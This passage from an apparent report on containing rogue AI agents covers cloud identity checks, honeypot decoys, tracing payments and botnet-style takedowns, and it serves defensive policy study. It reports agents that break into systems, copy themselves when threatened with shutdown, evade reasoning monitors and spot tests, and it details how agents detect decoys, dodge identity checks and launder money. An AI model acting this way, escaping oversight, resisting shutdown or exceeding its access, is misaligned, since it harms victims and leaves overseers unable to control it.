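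Financial KYC rules don't fill this gap because they apply to businesses that handle money for others. Mining Rig Rentals, an American company that rents out cryptocurrency-mining hardware, claims to be exempt from the standard checks on these grounds, although it makes some exceptions. Mining hardware generally can't run language models, but a company that rents out GPUs might make a similar argument.

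The European Union appears to have no general rule requiring cloud companies to verify their customers either. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies to protect their own systems and report significant incidents, but its rules on verifying customers' details concern domain names. The Digital Services Act requires some online marketplaces to identify their traders, but that wouldn't cover an ordinary server rental.

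China has the strictest rules of the three. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires internet companies to get a customer's real identity before providing cloud services or server hosting, and to refuse service to anyone who won't give it. An agent could still use a stolen account or a willing helper, but investigators would at least have a name to start from.

A KYC check doesn't oblige anyone to shut an agent down. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives to deal with advanced models that go rogue and escape their guardrails. A legal power to shut agents down could help once a provider knew which one to stop.

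Better identity checks would probably not have prevented any of the 2026 incidents described so far. Those agents ran on computers that their developers or testers had provided, and when they needed more, they took over other people's accounts and machines. Identity checks would matter more for an agent that had left its developer's systems and was trying to rent computers elsewhere. It would have to either deceive the cloud company, which takes strategic skill, or break into somebody's machine, which mainly takes technical skill. Strict checks on rentals could therefore push technically skilled agents towards breaking in, which the victim might notice but which would give the cloud company no new customer to check.

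## Would honeypots catch rogue agents?

Defenders can place decoys among the machines a rogue agent might break into. These decoys would probably catch many careless agents inside a well-prepared private network. They would catch far fewer on the open internet, where decoys are rare and ordinary scripts constantly set them off.

### How a decoy raises an alarm

A network honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server, database or account. The defender keeps it apart from real systems, records everything that reaches it and alerts staff. The method dates back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon et al., 2026).

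A planted credential is a cheaper kind of honeypot. The defender creates a password or access key that opens nothing valuable, leaves it where an intruder would look, and sets the login system to raise an alarm when anyone tries it. An intruder can't find out whether the credential works without using it, so even one that suspects a trap has to risk setting off the alarm or leave the credential alone.

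A honeypot might have worked against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. On July 10, the agents found 14 working credentials. If the company had planted a fake one beside them, the agents could have set off a clear alarm before they reached its production secrets the next morning, though someone would still have had to respond.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues say honeypots produce almost no false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. This is true inside a private network, but on the public internet, scripts constantly try every machine they can reach, so contact with a honeypot there is, by itself, very weak evidence of a rogue agent.

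AI researchers also use the word "honeypot" for staged tests of a model's behaviour. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) describes Anthropic's Siren, which puts agents in simulations that tempt them to misbehave. Siren helps researchers predict what a model might do, whereas a network decoy can catch an agent that is already misbehaving.

### How likely is an agent to touch a decoy?

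The exposure formula applies here, with the share of decoys among the agent's targets as the risk per step. If 2% of the targets are decoys and the agent makes 100 independent tries, it touches at least one with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. It has an even chance of doing so by its 35th try. These figures are illustrative, and they change a lot with the agent's behaviour and the number of decoys:

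| Situation | Decoys among targets tried | Tries | Chance of touching at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless agent | 2% | 100 | 87% |
| Agent avoids a quarter of decoys | 1.5% | 100 | 78% |
| Agent avoids nine in ten decoys | 0.2% | 100 | 18% |
| Careless agent that makes few tries | 2% | 10 | 18% |
| Careless agent where decoys are very rare | 0.01% | 100 | 1% |

The last row is probably closest to the open internet. Amazon's MadPot, one of the largest honeypot networks, has tens of thousands of sensors. If there were 50,000 decoys among 500 million reachable machines, the share of decoys would be 0.01%. A company can make the share of decoys in its own network as high as it likes.

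Decoys are also less likely to catch an agent if they look alike. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of recognising a decoy before touching it. If it judges each decoy separately, it has a 63% chance of touching at least one over 100 tries. If all the decoys share a telltale sign, the agent recognises either all of them or none, and the chance falls to 43%.

Avoiding decoys is hard even for professionals. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which 120 security testers explored a network containing honeypots. All 120 interacted extensively with the honeypots, even when they knew that the network contained decoys. A strategically weak agent would probably do no better, particularly if it tries every credential it finds. The experimental worm described earlier kept returning to machines that it couldn't break into, and a decoy that can't be broken into would look like another such machine.

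Defenders can improve their odds of catching a rogue agent by imitating what it needs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys around GPU clusters, stores of cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. An agent that needs computing power or money would have a reason to try these, wherever it came from.

### Telling an agent from a person or a script

Anyone running a decoy on the public internet has to work out what kind of visitor it has attracted. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy that the organisation Palisade Research built for this purpose. Palisade modified Cowrie, an existing honeypot that imitates a server accepting remote logins. Palisade ran the decoy at ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it names that suggested sensitive government systems, and listed it on search engines that hackers use.

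The decoy combined two tests. The first was a prompt injection, which is text meant to give instructions to any language model that reads it. The login message, some files and the output of common commands contained an instruction to run an unusual command. A simple script would ignore the instruction because it doesn't understand English, but a curious person might comply, so the decoy also measured how quickly the visitor replied. In the researchers' trials, agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Response time alone would not have distinguished agents from most scripts, which are just as fast.

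A visitor that followed the injected instructions counted as a potential agent, and one that also replied quickly counted as a confirmed agent. One early suspect followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

By January 2025, after about three months, the project had recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. In December 2025, its public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed about 16.6 million interactions and 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed. The latest count, from Mittelsteadt and colleagues, is over 21 million interactions by early 2026, with no change in the number of potential or confirmed agents. The 14 potential agents came from only seven addresses, so some may be the same agent returning.

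The decoy could only count agents that fell for its injection, and models have become much better at noticing injections, so the low count doesn't show that hacking agents are extremely rare. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had agents based on five recent models attack decoys, some of which contained an injection asking for the model's name. The injection didn't get the real name in any of 30 runs. The count of 14 may therefore have stopped rising because newer agents no longer fall for the injection.

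The same researchers had much more success by making the question part of the service. Their decoy refuses to open a connection until the visitor states which model it is using, as if the software needed to know. In 14 of 15 runs, the agent correctly named its model. The decoy then asks for short pieces of writing, such as a maintenance log entry, before it hands over some fake keys. Models have recognisable writing habits, so Pasquini and colleagues can also use the text to identify the model.

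Combining the name an agent gave with its writing identified the right model out of 15 in 90–92% of runs, even though agents often gave false names without being told to. In one run, an agent based on Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 41 different names, most of them not its own. When the researchers told agents to lie about their identity, the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, but their writing still identified the right model in 77% of those runs.

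Another decoy identifies the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools. It leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the visitor gives up, because different harnesses have different time limits. It also leaks three credentials in different formats and checks which ones come back intact, since some harnesses hide parts of credentials from the model. A third test checks whether requests arrive together or one by one. Combined, the three tests identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

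These results come from a laboratory, but a small deployment on the internet has also recorded attack attempts, including one by DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness the researchers had not studied. The researchers call such findings sparse, so we still don't have a good estimate of how many agents are attacking machines online.

### Would capable models recognise the decoys?

The main objection to honeypots is that a capable agent will recognise them. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) tested this with decoys that imitated 16 web applications. They told the attacking agents that they might be facing a honeypot and could leave if they thought so. The agents recognised the great majority of decoys that followed fixed rules. When a language model wrote the decoy's replies, the agents recognised the decoy only 24% of the time on average. When they did, it was usually because the replies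 were slow or contradicted each other.

That 24% may now be too optimistic for defenders, because the attackers used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Instructions also affect how well an agent recognizes honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking tool, Rouxii, that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, but in only 19% without them. A strategically weak agent may not think to look for such a list, though a person could easily give it one.

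However, agents often recognise a decoy too late to avoid detection. In the experiment by Vero and colleagues, the agents sent an average of about 31 requests to each fixed-rule decoy, even though they usually recognised it. Inside a private network, a single request would be enough to raise the alarm, so an agent that left after 31 requests would already have been detected, though the defender would learn less about it than if it had stayed.

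Some agents keep attacking a machine after identifying it as a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues looked closely at 21 runs in which the decoy contained an injection. Every agent noticed the injection, and in 12 runs the agent also called the machine a honeypot or trap. Those agents told their operator about it and kept attacking. That looks like poor strategy, but they were following orders to attack. A rogue agent with its own goals might be more careful.

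### Why recognising a test is different

Models also show signs of recognising laboratory tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that this model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

This is worrying for anyone who relies on such tests, but we can't infer from it how many decoy servers the model would avoid. Everything in a laboratory test is artificial, so any detail can reveal that it is a test, such as an implausible task or a careless file name. Pasquini and colleagues excluded 20 runs from their analysis of suspicion because the agents had looked up the name of the laboratory's machine, which contained the word "trap". On a real network, nearly everything is genuine, and the agent has to identify the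 few decoys from small technical details.

The agent's best response to a honeypot also differs from its best response to a test. If it recognises a test, it can behave well until the test ends. It can avoid a decoy server it recognises and attack the next one, but it may already have set off an alarm. A planted credential is even harder to recognise, because a good one looks exactly like a real one.

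Agents can also make the opposite error and treat a real system as part of a test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this when it attacked real companies and explained away the evidence that the internet was real. Honeypots might easily catch an agent like that, since it would have little reason to avoid decoys or to spare real victims.

Some agents are instead too suspicious. In tests by Vero and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI recognised model-written decoys more often than the other agents did, but it wrongly called real applications honeypots at a similarly high rate. An agent that leaves whenever it suspects a trap will abandon some real targets, so decoys may protect nearby machines even when they catch no agents.

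### What the defender still doesn't know

A hit on a decoy gives the defender a network address, but the agent may be somewhere else, working through a rented server or another victim's computer. In one case that daily.dev describes, a decoy website recorded 58 requests in 19 minutes from a visitor that behaved like an AI agent. All the requests came through one Tor network exit point, so the address didn't show where the visitor was.

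The decoy doesn't reveal who is responsible either. Knowing the model and harness narrows the search, but thousands of people may use the same combination. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that nobody has solved how to tell an agent under human control from one outside it. Investigators sometimes get lucky. In July 2026, the security team Unit 42 learned a great deal about one AI-run attack because the agent had put its home directory on a public file server, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*.

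Attribution is much easier inside an AI company, which knows which agents it is running and what each may access. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest planting fake files that look like a model's parameters. An agent that opens one is acting outside its permitted task, and the company should be able to identify it from its own records. This could have helped with several of the 2026 incidents, because those agents started on their developers' or testers' machines. OpenAI's staff might also have found an opened fake file harder to dismiss than the network scan they saw in June, since a hacking test gives an agent no reason to open another model's parameters.

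To find the agent's other copies, a defender needs more than one hit. The defender can put a different credential in each decoy, so that if someone uses it from another machine, that machine is probably connected to the one that took it. AlienVault OTX's *AI-Native security platform* describes a decoy server for AI tools that about 1,000 sources reached between May and July 2026. Only 24 exploited it, but three stolen credentials were later used against a live Amazon cloud account, twice to run AI models. The thieves may have been people, but the same method would work on agents.

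If an agent uses a hosted model, the model company could also search its records for the text the agent wrote for a decoy. This could identify the agent's account, and perhaps other accounts doing similar things. It wouldn't work if the agent runs its own copy of an open-weight model, or if the company doesn't keep that customer's requests.

A decoy that pretends to be a free model service could reveal even more. A rogue agent that had lost its account and needed a new model might connect to it and send its plans to the defenders. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that one such decoy received a real coding agent's session history, file listings and list of tools. But somebody had advertised this decoy as a free service, so the session could have belonged to an innocent programmer.

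Defenders could also try to take over the attacking machine. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes seven decoys that the security firm NebuSec designed against ARTEX, an open-source hacking agent. In laboratory tests, six ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's container in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh did so in all eight of its runs. Code running there might reveal where the agent is and what it has been doing. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such methods can amount to hacking back, which limits who can use them. The attacking machine could also belong to another of the agent's victims.

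## Could investigators follow the money?

Investigators could often trace the payments of a rogue agent that rents computing power. But the first few copies cost so little to run that their payments probably wouldn't reveal them early, and an agent that steals computing power may make no payments at all.

An agent needs money mainly for computing, though it might also spend it on a phone number, a website address or a person's help. Mythos 5, for example, thought it needed money for a phone number during its attack on PyPI.

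### What it costs to run a copy

The table shows what it would cost to run copies day and night for a year. The first two rows use the rental prices Air and colleagues give for the hardware in their self-copying experiments. The third uses Bollinger and colleagues' estimate of $75 a day for an agent that relies on a hosted model and generates five million tokens (short pieces of text) a day.

| How the copy runs | Price | One copy for a year | 100 copies for a year |
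| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rented A100 | $1–2 an hour | $9,000–18,000 | $0.9–1.8 million |
| Two rented H100s | $5–8 an hour | $44,000–70,000 | $4.4–7.0 million |
| Hosted model | $75 a day | $27,000 | $2.7 million |
| Stolen computing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Copies on hacked machines need no income because the victim pays for the hardware and electricity. Copies that use a stolen cloud account or their developer's own computers don't need any either, and that covers nearly all the rogue agents documented in 2026. ROME, which mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's processors, is the only one known to have done something that normally earns money.

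A copy that rents its hardware could cover the rent with very little crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the average loss at $20,699 per complaint to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. One theft of that size would pay for 14 to 28 months of renting an A100. Running 100 copies on A100s would take 42 to 85 such thefts a year, compared with the more than one million complaints the center received in 2025.

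An agent might also ask for money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 to Truth Terminal, an experimental language model with an online following. That would rent an A100 GPU for roughly three to six years. The project was partly performance art, though, so other agents might not find donors as easily.

Money matters more once the agent starts to multiply. Suppose ten copies on rented A100s double every two days. Their rent over the first ten days would be roughly $21,000 to $43,000, or one or two average thefts. By day 20 there would be about 10,000 copies, costing $250,000 to $490,000 a day. An agent would have trouble stealing that much unnoticed. A lack of money could therefore keep the number of rented copies small, but it would do little to stop the agent from getting started.

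### Tracing a payment through a bank

Suppose an agent tricks a company into paying a false invoice for $20,000. It needs a bank account to receive the money. American banks have to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, and only people and legal entities such as companies can legally open one. The agent would therefore need a stolen identity, a person willing to receive the money, or control of a real company's account. In each case, investigators would have a name to start from, though it might belong to another victim.

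The company's bank knows which account received the payment. If the company reports the fraud, its bank can ask for the money back, and the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze it through a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. If some of the money has already moved to another bank, the FBI can ask that bank to freeze it.

Following the money works best when the victim reports the theft before the thief moves the money. In August 2025, home buyers reported that they had sent more than $449,000 to a fraudster's account, and the full amount was still there when the FBI asked the bank to freeze it. An agent could easily move the money within seconds. The banks would still have records of where it went, but investigators might have to get them from several companies and countries. The FBI says a single account takeover can involve 50 or more transfers to different accounts at the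 same time.

### Tracing a payment through cryptocurrency

Any program can create a self-hosted cryptocurrency wallet without an identity check, because a secret key controls the wallet instead of a company. The Financial Action Task Force, or FATF (2026), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, points out that no regulated company is involved when money moves directly between two such wallets. Nobody therefore has a duty to report a suspicious transfer.

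Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, which shows the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time, but not who owns the addresses. Analysts look for patterns that suggest several addresses have the same owner, and for transfers to addresses whose owners they have already identified. Burns Koven (2026), of the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, told a US Senate committee that one identified payment to a scam business can often lead investigators to hundreds of other victims' payments.

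Investigators can often get a name when the money reaches an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Many countries require exchanges to identify their customers. Under the "Travel Rule", exchanges also have to pass on details of the sender and recipient with each transfer. FATF found that 83% of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed laws to implement this rule, but almost half of those had not yet acted to supervise or enforce it.

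Whether anyone can freeze the money depends on the currency. Nobody can freeze bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet, but a stablecoin, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar, has an issuer that can often block an address or destroy the coins in it. Issuers could freeze a lot of criminal money this way, because stablecoins made up 84% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions by value in 2025, according to a Chainalysis estimate in FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). But after an issuer froze more than $29 million linked to a Cambodian financial group, the group launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

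Human criminals usually need other people's help to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain* describes laundering networks that depend on informal brokers and on money mules, people who receive and pass on funds for criminals. An agent could sometimes do without this help because some computing providers accept stablecoins directly.

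Investigators would then be unable to get names from the exchange, but the seller of computing could be more useful, because it knows which machine the payment rented and can switch it off. This works only if investigators recognise the seller's address on the ledger and the seller cooperates.

### How much money do investigators recover?

| Money | Amount | Frozen or recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
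| All losses reported to the FBI's complaint center in 2025 | $20.9 billion | About 3% frozen |
| Cases in the FBI's freezing process in 2025 | $1.16 billion | 58% frozen |
| Theft from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit in 2025 | $1.46 billion | 3.8% recovered by June 2025 |

The 58% covers only 3,900 incidents, or about one in 260 complaints. These incidents involved about $300,000 each on average, roughly 14 times the average loss across all complaints. The FBI helped freeze $679 million, only about 3% of all reported losses, and victims may not get the frozen money back.

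The ByBit theft shows how little identifying the thieves can help recover the money. Investigators blamed North Korea, and anyone could watch the stolen money move on public ledgers, but the thieves still laundered $160 million within 48 hours. The recovery figure in the table, from Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address Illicit Finance Risks* (2025), amounts to about $55 million.

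Other estimates for 2025 also suggest that analysts can identify far more criminal money than anyone stops. Chainalysis attributed $154 billion in cryptocurrency to illicit activity. It also estimated that criminals laundered more than $82 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Renting A100s for 100 copies of an agent would cost about 0.001% of the $154 billion.

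These rates probably understate how effective investigators would be against a strategically weak agent. North Korea took about 59% of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), so some of the world's most experienced launderers have a large effect on the theft figures. A weak agent would probably make more mistakes than they do.

Investigators also wouldn't have to recover the money to succeed, because their main goal would be to find the rogue agent's machines. A single payment could be enough if it led them to a cloud account that the provider could close. North Korea's hackers, in contrast, can carry on after investigators identify them because their government protects them.

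But agents may also have advantages over human criminals. People usually want to spend their money on houses, cars and other things that require ordinary currency, while an agent could spend nearly all of its money on computing. An agent can also watch many accounts day and night and move money as soon as it arrives. Stealing and hiding money can also take technical skill without much strategic skill. For example, FATF warns that criminals may use AI agents to find flaws in cryptocurrency software, then split up the stolen money and move it so quickly that it becomes harder to trace and freeze.

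All these figures also leave out crimes that nobody has reported or identified. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* doesn't cover Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, but it has no separate category for agents that act on their own. Nobody can calculate a recovery rate for rogue agents until investigators have traced some.

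### Where poor strategy would hurt an agent

Reusing an account is probably the mistake that helps investigators most. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI got the account frozen. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the fraud, so it contacted the city's bank, which recalled the payment. The account's owner was the victim of another scam, and someone had told them to send $1 million to Hong Kong.

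An agent could make the same mistake with a cryptocurrency wallet. If it uses one wallet to pay for 100 copies at 20 providers, a single identified payment could lead investigators to all 20. The providers can't easily find such copies on their own, since each sees only its own customers. The agent also can't delete the payment records on a public ledger, though it might delete the logs on a machine it controls.

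Conspicuous transfers would also make a rogue agent easier to catch. If it stole $100 million, it could pay for thousands of copies of itself, but exchanges and analysts around the world would start watching the money. An agent with better judgement might steal only what it needed.

An agent that needs human help also has to decide whom to trust, and it may choose badly if it is a poor judge of people. North Korean IT workers who took remote jobs at American companies under false identities relied on people in the United States to keep laptops running for them. A helper like this can steal the money, talk to the police or hand over every message the agent has sent.

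Poor strategy would matter much less if an agent's payments were small and fast. Renting a single A100 costs $24 to $48 a day, so the payments would look like those of a student or a small company. Sending the money quickly takes no planning.

Lax rules in some countries would also help a careless agent. FATF describes offshore exchanges that deliberately lower their identity checks, and some that advise customers to give false information. An agent could find such an exchange without careful research by applying to many and using whichever accepted it, though each failed application could leave a record. Supervisors also know little about direct transfers between self-hosted wallets. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated these transfers, 58 considered them high-risk, but only 31 of 133 reported collecting and assessing data on how common they are.

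### Payment systems built for AI agents

Since 2025, technology companies have introduced payment systems that let agents buy things without a person approving each purchase. Only some of these systems identify a responsible person.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digital mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. If the agent pays by card or from a bank account, the bank has already checked the account holder's identity. An investigator could therefore trace a suspicious purchase to a customer and compare it with what that customer authorised.

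Coinbase's x402, in contrast, lets an agent pay a website directly in stablecoins. A signature from the agent's wallet proves that the agent controls the money, but does not identify who is responsible for the agent. An exchange should know the customer if the wallet belongs to one of its accounts, but there may be no customer to find if the agent created the wallet itself. Coinbase has promoted x402 as a way for agents to buy their own computing, so it could be useful to a rogue agent that had obtained stablecoins.

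British and European rules already require a person to take part in many electronic payments. The payer generally has to prove their identity in two independent ways, using something they know, something they have or a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Ashurst, another law firm, says this requirement also applies when an agent starts a payment for someone or sets up a mandate for later payments. A rogue agent could struggle to pass this check by itself, but it could misuse a mandate that a person had already approved.

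It is much less clear who has to pay when an agent goes beyond its instructions, and Ashurst considers the question unresolved. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the person responsible for an agent's payments needs enough control over the system, which is difficult because the agent is meant to act on its own.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said in March 2026 that it would consider whether payments made by AI agents need new or different rules. Payment Expert (2026) calls this the FCA's most concrete commitment on agent payments yet, since the regulator had previously preferred to apply existing rules. Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent because current identity checks are designed for payments started by a person. The firm also reports that the Mills review recommended a new approach to supervising agents.

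The payments industry has started to discuss "Know Your Agent" checks to complement existing checks on customers and businesses. Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* quotes an industry representative who expects companies to need common standards within about a year. Such checks could help a bank notice that a registered shopping agent had started renting GPUs. They would be less useful against an unregistered agent, unless sellers could tell such agents apart from human customers and refused their payments.

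## Could police and courts stop an agent with no person behind it?

Police and courts could take away the machines, accounts and servers that a rogue agent relies on, even if they never found a person to charge. They have done this to large networks of infected computers, but one of the best-known operations took about a year to prepare and another took about two. Police are therefore more likely to clean up after a rogue agent than to catch it early.

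### Powers that don't need a suspect

Nobody can arrest a piece of software, and it has no reason to fear prison. Threatening to shut an agent down might even backfire. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had instructions to keep a service running, and the agents often responded to such a threat by copying themselves.

However, many police powers apply to machines and companies, and would work whether or not a person was behind the attack:

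- Investigators can demand records from a cloud company, a model company or a bank, usually with a subpoena or a warrant.
- With a court's permission, they can seize a server or take over a web address, which cuts off any copies that depend on it.
- A court can order a provider to suspend an account or disconnect a machine.
- In the United States, a judge can issue a warrant that lets the FBI delete malicious software from infected computers remotely, without asking their owners.

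Since 2016, a federal rule has allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches of damaged computers in many parts of the United States. The rule covers investigations of a specific computer crime that requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If investigators already knew that no person had meant to break in, a judge might question whether there was a crime to investigate. This probably wouldn't delay the first warrant, because investigators rarely know at the start who or what is behind an attack.

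Legal demands for records can be slow to produce much. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When the state sued in November, its lawyers said OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

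During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A loss of control could be anything from a minor lapse to a break-in, so this number is hard to compare with the incidents described earlier. But most of those incidents became known because a company chose to search its own records and publish the results. A subpoena is one of the few ways outsiders can learn about incidents that companies don't disclose.

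### What two botnet takedowns involved

The closest precedent for removing a rogue agent is the takedown of a botnet, a network of infected computers that run commands sent by whoever controls them.

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and grew into one of the most widely used tools for breaking into computers. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its servers and redirected the infected machines to police servers, according to The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’*. Packet Storm's *Emotet* puts the planning time at two years. The police later used their servers to delete Emotet from those machines. But some of the people behind it were still free, and Emotet returned in November 2021 with the help of another network of infected machines.

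The other operation targeted PlugX, a program the hacking group Mustang Panda used for spying. The US government says China paid the group to develop its version. One variant was a worm that copied itself onto USB drives. According to research by the French security company Sekoia, described by SecurityWeek, the worm spread so widely that its operators probably couldn't manage all the infected machines and abandoned their server. The worm kept spreading afterward.

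All copies of this variant contacted the same internet address. In September 2023, Sekoia bought the address for $7, The Record reported. Whoever held it could send commands to the infected machines, including a built-in command that made PlugX delete itself. By July 2024, French police had taken control of the infrastructure, according to Courthouse News. The FBI tested the command to make sure it wouldn't damage anything else, and obtained the first of nine warrants in August. By the time the last warrant expired on January 3, 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

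| | Emotet | PlugX worm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First appeared | 2014 | Around 2020 |
| Preparation | 2 years of planning | 11 months from Sekoia's purchase to the first US warrant |
| Size | About 1.6 million computers in the ten months before the takedown, by a US count | 90,000–100,000 internet addresses contacting the server each day |
| Countries | Authorities from 8 took part | Infections in more than 170 |
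| Afterwards | Returned after about ten months | USB drives could reinfect cleaned machines |

Over six months, 2.5 million internet addresses contacted Sekoia's server, and some reports give this much larger figure as the number of machines infected with PlugX. The true number was probably far lower, because one computer can use many addresses in that time and the worm gave its victims no unique identifiers. Even so, the American operation removed only a small part of the network.

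PlugX also shows how long software can last with nobody controlling it. Almost four years after its launch, tens of thousands of machines were still contacting an abandoned server for commands. Sekoia's *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) warned that even a "dead" botnet is dangerous, because anyone who took over the server or intercepted its traffic could send the machines new commands. Conficker, a worm from November 2008, lasted even longer. Within months, a group of companies was blocking the addresses from which it received commands, but it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines in 2015.

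### Why a rogue agent would be harder to remove

PlugX was unusually easy to remove because every copy contacted one address and would delete itself on command. A rogue agent's copies might do neither. Sekoia also proposed a more thorough method that would run new code on each infected machine and clean its USB drives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Police would probably need a similar method for an agent, but a judge might be more reluctant to approve it because it is more likely to damage the owner's files. Police might also have to adapt the code to each machine, since the copies that Air and colleagues studied set themselves up in different ways.

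An agent that needs a hosted model is more like PlugX, because the model company can cut off every copy it can identify. A strategically weak agent may also depend on other shared services. The agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on one message board and kept files in a single storage account, so seizing these could have disrupted them badly. But they could recover in ways PlugX couldn't. After OpenAI wiped their first board, they had a new one within about a day of the tests resuming.

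Police would have to move much faster than they did against Emotet or PlugX. If investigators took two weeks to get a warrant and the agent's copies doubled every two days, there would be 128 times as many copies by the time the warrant arrived, provided the agent could find enough machines. A smaller operation could be quicker, though. Police could ask a cloud company to suspend five rented servers the same day, without developing special software.

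Borders would add to the delay. The American warrants covered only computers in the United States, so other countries had to carry out their own removals, using a method that France shared through Europol, the European police agency, as Security Affairs reported. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the chain of copies crossed four countries within three hours, so removing it could have required action under four legal systems.

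Police can sometimes keep an operation secret until it is over. A court allowed the US Justice Department to delay announcing the PlugX removals until January 2025, according to The Record. Secrecy could be more important against an agent, because an agent can read the news. But a strategically weak agent might not think to check the news, or might not realise that police had seized its server.

A rogue agent with nobody behind it would be easier to deal with than a criminal group in one respect, because it would be gone once its last copy was deleted. Emotet, by contrast, had people who wanted to rebuild it. The agent's developer would still have to fix whatever made it go rogue, or another agent built on the same model could go rogue too.

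### Who would be in charge?

An AI safety researcher on an online forum asked which government agency would have to shut down a rogue AI, and found little earlier discussion of practical questions, such as the legal position if the AI ran on Amazon's cloud. The researcher guessed that the best candidate was a cybercrime unit within the US Department of Defense. The UK's AISI seemed to understand the problem best but didn't seem equipped to pursue an AI across borders. The researcher thought that whichever agency has the job should at least practise shutting down a simulated rogue AI.

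The US position is somewhat clearer than this suggests. A 2016 presidential directive put the Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, in charge of investigating and disrupting major cyberattacks, and gave the Department of Homeland Security the job of helping victims protect their systems. Neither job requires a human attacker. In June 2026, the White House also ordered the Justice Department to prioritise enforcing existing hacking laws against AI-enabled break-ins and autonomous agents, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026).

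The US government can also act through the developer. In mid-2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. This effectively disabled both models for every customer, according to *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026). The order was an export control unrelated to any rogue agent, but it shows that the government can make a company switch off a hosted model. Doing so to stop one agent would badly disrupt everyone else who uses the model, and would not affect copies of an open-weight model.

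Other rules require companies to tell the government about an incident but don't specify who has to end it. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of a critical incident is fairly narrow, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify. Even if it did, 15 days is longer than the agents spent attacking the company.

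Csernatoni and Pawlak think European Union rules pay too much attention to whether a product is safe when it enters the market and too little to what an agent does afterwards. They want shared channels for reporting strange behaviour by agents, and argue that oversight should cover the legal authority to cut hostile actors off from computing, hosting and payments. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and some of the most capable hacking agents may first appear among those systems.

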